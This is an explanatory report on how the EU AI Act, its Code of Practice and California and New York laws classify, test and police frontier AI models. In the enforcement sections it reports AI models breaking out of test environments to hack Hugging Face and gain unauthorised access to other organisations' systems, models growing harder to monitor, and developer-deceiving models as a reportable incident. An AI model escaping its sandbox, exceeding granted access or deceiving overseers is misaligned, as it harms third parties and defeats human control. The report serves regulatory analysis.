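For the first argument, the provider needs evidence of what the model can do. If training is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts of benchmark results based on smaller runs. The guidelines also strongly advise the provider to describe the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission then considers whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so an argument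 that might succeed at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be harder to make at 10^26.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file. A rejection confirms that the extra duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider.

The Commission can reverse its acceptance if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. In either case, the provider must notify the Commission again. The Commission can also designate the same model later using the criteria in Annex XIII, for instance if the model gains a large number of users.

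### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, without an alert from the scientific panel. The extra duties apply retroactively only if the provider should have notified the Commission and did not.

A provider whose model has been designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment, but the European Commission's text of Article 52 requires the request to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

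The new panel's 60 members serve two-year terms, and their work includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had by then applied for almost a year, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026.

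It is unclear how often providers and the Commission have used these procedures, including how many notifications and contested classifications there have been. News reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to mention any designation or panel alert, but this is weak evidence that there have been none. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to protection for trade secrets, so designations should eventually appear there.

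The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent in late August 2026, are better evidence that the Commission already treats some models as posing systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office must therefore have had some way to identify systemic-risk models, most likely the compute presumption and the providers' own notifications.

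### ESM3 and the limits of designation

Designation should cover dangerous models trained with too little compute to cross the threshold. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) test this on ESM3, a family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or a description of its function, and the model fills in what is missing. The three models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest for research, but the larger two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

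Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests, and turning it into a weapon. These judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Nobody has measured the danger, but it is plausible enough to justify asking for an evaluation.

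The Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, so it would first have to show that ESM3 is one. As a biological model, ESM3 otherwise seems a natural candidate, since Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences.

There is a reasonable case that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. It can generate new proteins, predict their structure, derive a sequence from a structure, and label what proteins do. Other developers can build these functions into their own software, and even the smallest version has more than the one billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98. But these tasks all belong to protein science, and the Act does not specify whether generality within a single field is enough. The case is weaker under the guidelines because ESM3 does not generate human language, or images or video from text. ESM3 also resembles one of the guidelines' examples, a model for physical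 systems that is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

They also argue that even the smallest version passes the compute part of the test, and they report its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure does not fit the other numbers in the paper. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens would use about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the test's 10^23 FLOP threshold. The reported figure fits the 98-billion-parameter model much better, especially if that model was trained on the data more than once. So the large model probably passes the compute part of the test but fails on its outputs, while the freely available model, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, probably fails on both.

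This weakens their case for the open model but does not defeat it, because the Commission can depart from its own test when a model is general enough. It would have to show capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ESM3 is far less capable than a leading chatbot at most tasks. The Commission's best argument would be that Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, which suggests comparing a protein model with other protein models. However, Article 3(64) sets the standard by the most advanced general-purpose models and does not mention separate fields.

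Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission interpret generality broadly, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines to match. The guidelines could, for example, treat a model as general-purpose if it performs many distinct tasks within one specialised field. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models, whether or not they are general-purpose, would be a more secure solution but would take much longer. They also suggest using other laws, such as the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list biological models.

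Designation would have limited practical effect on the open model, because the provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Any effect could also be delayed. Under the Commission's FAQ, providers of models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. ESM3's developers described it in a paper in July 2024, so it may well qualify for the later date.

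Lowering the compute threshold would not close the gap shown by this case. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it cannot designate a model that does not meet the definition of general-purpose, however dangerous that model may be.

### Is being among the most advanced models enough?

Article 51(1) appears to make high-impact capabilities sufficient for classifying a model as posing systemic risk, since the model need only meet "any" of the article's conditions. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that these capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky merely because it was among the most capable.

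The European Commission explains in its 2024 questions and answers that the Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it is one of the most advanced at the time. Under the guidelines, this classification takes effect as soon as the model has high-impact capabilities. Whether the model actually poses systemic risk becomes a separate issue only if the provider tries to show that it does not.

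The wording of Article 52(2) fits the Commission's view better. It lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk although it meets the condition in point (a). If that condition required proof of systemic risk, no model that met it could be free of such risk. But Article 52(2) also partly supports Hacker and colleagues, because under it capability alone does not always keep a model in the class.

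The disagreement is therefore mainly about who must prove what, and whether safeguards count when classifying a model. Hacker and colleagues would leave a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP out of the class if its provider's protections against misuse removed the systemic risk. The Commission would keep the model in and treat the protections as part of how the provider meets its duties. The Commission's rule seems safer for a regulator, since safeguards can fail.

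Even if systemic risk needs separate proof, it is hard to say when a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues set out three possible meanings. The first covers only categories of risk that exist solely in the most advanced models. This would include very little, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The second covers harms that the most advanced models make significantly more likely or more severe. Help with biological weapons could then qualify, even though weaker models offer a little. The third and broadest covers risks from any ability the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if ordinary models share it.

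Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest meaning but conclude that the second meaning fits the law best, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute. A serious harm, such as large-scale discrimination, may therefore fall outside the definition if old and new models cause it at about the same rate. They also point to the severe damage done by fake nude pictures, which people have made with older image models that had no frontier capabilities.

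They also identify a problem with the relative standard. A model once among the most advanced could leave the class when better models appear, even though it is no less dangerous and just as many people use it. If progress slowed and many models performed about equally well, it would also be hard to tell which were the most advanced.

The first of these problems is less serious than it looks because of the Act's procedure. A provider contests the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. Article 52 gives a right to later reassessment only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. The Act therefore provides no express way for a model that entered the class through the 10^25 presumption to leave merely because newer models have overtaken it, at least until the Commission raises the threshold. The problem is greater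 for designated models, since their providers could cite newer, stronger models as a new reason for reassessment.

Hacker and colleagues propose rewriting this part of the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule for which providers owe the heavier duties, which the Act currently combines. One provision would define systemic risk by the harm a model could do, whether or not the model was advanced. Another would assign the heavier duties using limits such as training compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Lawmakers could then exempt small companies from those duties or focus on the largest models without implying that all other models pose no systemic risk.

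## What must the provider of an EU systemic-risk model evaluate, and who checks?

The provider of a systemic-risk model has duties under two articles of the AI Act. Article 53, which applies to all general-purpose models, mostly requires documents. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models alone: providers must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The provider does nearly all of this work itself. The AI Office receives its reports, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand more information, test the model or order changes.

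### Documents for every model, tests for a few

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and what the tests found, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training content, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify works whose owners have opted out of data mining.

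Article 53 therefore requires a record of testing, but does not set how much testing a provider must do. Article 55 makes testing itself compulsory. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's table of both sets of duties, lists four additions:

- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks;
- monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents;
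- adequate cybersecurity.

Article 53 exempts an open-source provider from preparing the technical documentation and the information for other companies if the provider publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so an open-source provider whose model enters that class takes on the two documentation duties as well as the four duties of Article 55.

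### How the Code of Practice turns the duty into a procedure

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out an evaluation. That detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. All providers can use the Code's transparency and copyright chapters to show compliance with Article 53. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies subject to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

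The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in that chapter. A company that signs must first write a safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. In the framework, the company lists the trigger points at which it will run quick tests, such as when training reaches a certain stage or amount of compute. A company may thus use compute to schedule tests of a model that the law already covers because of its training compute.

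Before release, the company must carry out a full assessment in four steps.

1. Identify the risks. The company lists the systemic risks its model could pose. Four must always be on the list, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation working on responsible AI, points out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which the harm could happen.

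2. Analyse them. The company runs evaluations that are at least state of the art. These can include question sets, red-teaming, and studies of how much the model helps people with a harmful task. They must also include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody expected. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.

3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable. The company compares its findings with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework, mainly by what a model can do. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.

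4. Reduce the risks and reassess. If the risks are not acceptable, the company may not proceed. It can withhold or restrict the model and add safeguards, and it then starts again from the first step.

A poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, testers must match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools and more computing time. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks on its first attempt, but 60% with a debugger and ten attempts. The company should test it with the debugger and ten attempts, because a criminal group would use it that way.

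### What the AI Office receives, and when

The company reports its findings to the AI Office in a model report. Samwald and colleagues require the company to justify in the report why the risks are acceptable and to name the conditions under which they would no longer be. The report must also include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can look at what the model did as well as its score.

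Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, signs the Code. It learns on March 1, 2027 that a planned model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and it wants to release it on June 1. Its deadlines are as follows.

| Step | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks | March 15 |
| Complete the safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release | April 12 |
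| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days | April 19 |
| Submit the model report | By release | June 1 |
| Submit the model report late | Up to 15 business days after release | June 22 |
| Update the model report | At least every six months if the model is among the company's most capable | December 1 |

Larkspur may use the later June date only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and Larkspur promptly submits an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. It can skip the six-month update if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month. But if Larkspur plans a change that would undermine its safety case, such as further post-training or access to new tools, it must redo the assessment before releasing the change.

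None of these steps requires the AI Office to approve the model. Officials see the framework in advance, but the detailed test results can arrive on the day of release. The Code helps the AI Office find problems after release far more than it helps prevent them.

### Outside evaluators

The Code, but not the Act itself, requires qualified independent evaluators to assess the model before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company is exempt if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. In either case, it must justify the omission in its model report.

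The evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The version with few safeguards matters because testing the finished product may show only that its safeguards work, not what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed them.

Samwald and colleagues also require companies to give an adequate number of evaluators free access after release to the most capable model version on the market and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards, again with an exemption for models of comparable safety. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow basic rules on security and user data. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would,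 for example, materially increase the risk.

These protections are useful, but the company still chooses its own evaluators, and "reasonable efforts" is a fairly loose test when few organisations can do the work. The standard for qualified evaluators has also been slow to settle. In a call for workshop participants, the European Commission said the AI Office was still developing requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

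### Incidents, security and small companies

A company must report a serious incident soon after it learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect so. The Code's deadlines for the initial report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights;
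- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must send a final report that analyses the root cause.

For cybersecurity, the company decides which attackers it must be able to keep out, including its own staff, and protects the model accordingly. This duty ends when the company publishes the weights, because they can then no longer be stolen. It also does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. A company that publishes its weights still has to choose safeguards that suit its method of release, and Samwald and colleagues mention attackers who fine-tune a model to remove its protections.

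Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, may write less detailed model reports. They can ask the AI Office for help giving outside evaluators access, and can have one board member oversee risk where a larger company would need a committee. The ten commitments do not exempt them from evaluating their models.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

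Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. Meta, for instance, has to defend its own procedure. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with all three of its chapters in another way. The AI Office is therefore likely to judge even companies that rejected the Code against it.

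Signing the Code is expressly not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act reserves a presumption of conformity for companies that follow formal technical standards called European harmonised standards. The main benefit of signing is knowing which steps and documents the AI Office will look for.

### The AI Office's powers

In the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, the AI Office discussed companies' risk assessments with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as still the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers available when they are not enough.

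The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a provider for the documents it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to judge compliance. The provider must answer by the deadline.

The AI Office can then evaluate the model, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's text of Article 92 allows an evaluation if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

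*Article 93* also lets the Commission tell a provider to take measures to comply with Article 53, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a withdrawal or recall doesn't require such a concern and need only be necessary and appropriate. If a provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

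Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so one with €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, which include ignoring a request for information or refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

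These powers depend on officials hearing about problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its testing and evaluation work.

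### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on August 26. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

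By then the Commission also had specific incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. In both cases, harm came from tests of hacking ability, one of the risks the Code requires the companies to evaluate.

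On September 11 a Commission spokesperson told the AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It received the replies on November 24.

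Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not imposed any penalty by that date.

A formal case would have to address the Act's exemption for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The incidents happened during internal testing, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess the risks of that research.

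The exemption covers only the period before release, so it should be a much stronger defence if the model involved was still unreleased than if it was already on sale in the EU. Under the Code, both companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, which supports the Commission's side. However, a voluntary code cannot widen the Act, so these promises may affect the size of a fine more than the Commission's power to impose one.

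### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the duties of model providers largely unchanged. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning products used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or credit scoring. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The provider of a model that underlies a bank's credit-scoring tool must therefore already meet its own duties, even though the main rules for the tool don't apply yet.

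While lawmakers were still negotiating the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The final text supports this conclusion. The Commission's consolidated version of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows none in Article 53 or in the articles on information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines.

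The amendments will affect model companies more through the supervision of their products. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets the Office inspect those providers' premises and interview people. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide these powers for the models themselves.

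### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Critics object that companies control too much of this process. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including figures for compute and evaluation results.

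Even if companies report truthfully, they can treat equally dangerous models differently, because the Code lets each company define its own risk tiers. Suppose two companies each have a model that can guide a chemistry graduate, but not a beginner, through making a toxic agent. If one company treats help for graduates as unacceptable and the other draws the line at help for beginners, the first must hold its model back while the second may release its own. Both could be following the Code, provided they can justify their tiers.

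The tiers a company sets must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do, so that the company plans for a more dangerous successor. The company must use tiers for all four compulsory risks and explain to the AI Office why the tiers keep risk acceptable.

The Code's drafters defend its flexibility by arguing that the best ways to evaluate these models are still changing. If a statute named particular tests, companies would soon have to run outdated ones, and developers could train their models to pass the named tests. The Code instead requires state-of-the-art methods, so the standard rises as methods improve. Samwald and colleagues also want to give credit to companies that find a different method with equal or better results.

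This is a good reason to keep specific tests out of the law, but a weaker reason to let companies decide how much danger is acceptable, since a regulator could set that level and leave the choice of test open. Setting the level would be difficult, because it has to refer to something testers can measure, and the Commission would have to revise it as testers learned more. But it would at least prevent two companies from reaching opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

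Under the present rules, the AI Office has to challenge weak tiers case by case, which takes expert staff. According to Lawfare, a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Lawfare says the report recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another policy group, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

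## What do California, New York and Illinois require of developers above 10^26 operations?

California, New York and Illinois leave more to the developer than the EU does. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and then follow it, but the states don't say which tests the plan should include. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The three laws draw heavily on a stricter California bill that never took effect.

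### SB 1047 and the veto

According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

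The cost test would have raised the threshold in practice. On the assumptions in Clark's estimate, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million before any allowance for failed runs, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. If the price of compute had then halved, it would have needed 2.9 × 10^26. The threshold would have kept rising as chips improved, even if models just below it were becoming more dangerous.

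Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before using or releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, it would have been barred from releasing the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

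Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that he called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public. According to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, he mainly objected that the bill covered all large models whatever their risk, when he thought the state should concentrate on high-risk models of every size.

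That objection is partly right, because a small model can be dangerous and SB 1047 would have missed it. But for large models, the bill's compute and cost tests triggered planning, testing and audits, and only an unreasonable risk could block a release. The bill was therefore fairly close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, though its audits and paperwork were more demanding than a simple reporting duty.

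Newsom then set up a working group, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to Jackson, the group agreed that lawmakers should look beyond size when categorising models, for example at risk evaluations and at how widely people use the models. It also supported third-party risk evaluations.

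### What lawmakers removed from SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the working group's recommendations into law. It kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost test and added no measure of a model's risk. Lawmakers responded to the veto by reducing developers' duties, but they still selected models by training compute.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September 2025, describes the bill as "very light-touch". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Besides removing those, raising the revenue test and excluding smaller foundation models, lawmakers made these changes:

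- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.
- They let companies send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, where an earlier version had required publication.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

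Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it, and several other business groups said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it further. Removing the audits is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated purpose, since the working group had wanted outside evaluation.

### From foundation model to large frontier developer

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A company's duties under the law depend on four definitions, which AGORA reproduces.

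1. Is it a foundation model, with broad training data and many possible uses?

2. Is it a frontier model? Its training must take more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

3. Is the company a frontier developer? A company that intends to pass 10^26 qualifies on the first day of the run.

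4. Is it a large frontier developer? Its gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, must have exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. All of an affiliate's revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. So a laboratory with $20 million in sales is "large" if it belongs to a retailer with $40 billion in sales, while a start-up with the same sales as the laboratory is "large" only if a large investor controls it.

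The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. If a start-up's revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, it counts as a large developer only from January 1, 2028, and can release frontier models throughout 2027 under the lighter rules. This could matter quite often, because revenue in the industry can multiply within a year.

The legislature chose the test to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In SB 53's findings, it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

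### What each tier must do

Most of SB 53's safety duties concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law does not cover job losses or discrimination.

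Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the developer is not large, the report covers the company's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, with almost nothing about safety.

Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

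A large frontier developer has four further duties:

- It must publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year.
- Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework.
- It must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
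- It must give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the penalty of up to $1 million per violation as applying to large frontier developers. A smaller company that publishes no transparency report therefore seems to face no such fine. The fine is modest even for a large developer, at most 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company of similar size €15 million.

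The incident rules are also narrower than they sound. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, a bodily injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the developer probably has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer in this way.

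### How far California requires testing

Under SB 53, a developer's only duty to test comes from its own framework, and the bill sets no particular standards for the framework's contents, according to the committee analysis.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, promises in its framework to give every new model 200 hacking tasks and to let an outside team attack it for two weeks. If Larkspur releases a model after only one week of attacks, it breaks the law. A competitor that has promised only that senior staff will review the relevant evidence can release an equally capable model without running either test.

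It is less clear whether a developer could commit to no tests at all. The committee writes that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which suggests that they could. But the statute requires developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, so a framework that declined to assess them might not comply. This may not come up soon, because the major developers were publishing frameworks before the law required it.

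A developer can also change its plan, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. If Larkspur drops the outside attack on June 1 and releases its model on June 10, it can wait until July 1 to publish the new framework. However, it must publish its transparency report by June 10 and disclose there how far outside evaluators were involved, so an attentive reader might notice that something had changed.

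That report summarizes the company's assessments and results but may not give enough detail to repeat the tests. SB 1047 would have required that detail. The company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

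### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much closer to SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model (trained on that model or its outputs) using more than $5 million of compute.

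The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares New York's definitions with California's. New York did not require a frontier model to be a foundation model, so a weather model that met the compute and cost thresholds would have counted. New York also defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, regardless of its revenue.

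Large developers had to describe in detail how they would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The tests had to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more compute or combine it with other software, and whether it could evade control. Developers also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The act banned deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk. These duties would also have applied to most internal use, which the act counted as deployment.

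Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry against the stronger rules the sponsors wanted. She signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

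The amendment replaced nearly the whole text with California's definitions and duties. It removed the ban on risky deployment, the duty to record tests in enough detail to repeat them, and the clause on distillation. It also made the fines much smaller. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, where the earlier text allowed $10 million, and the limit for later violations is $3 million instead of $30 million.

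The remaining requirements are still somewhat stricter than SB 53's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so a vague promise to review the evidence is less likely to be enough. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. California lets a developer choose any reasonable schedule for its reports on internal use, but in New York a developer needs the state's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months.

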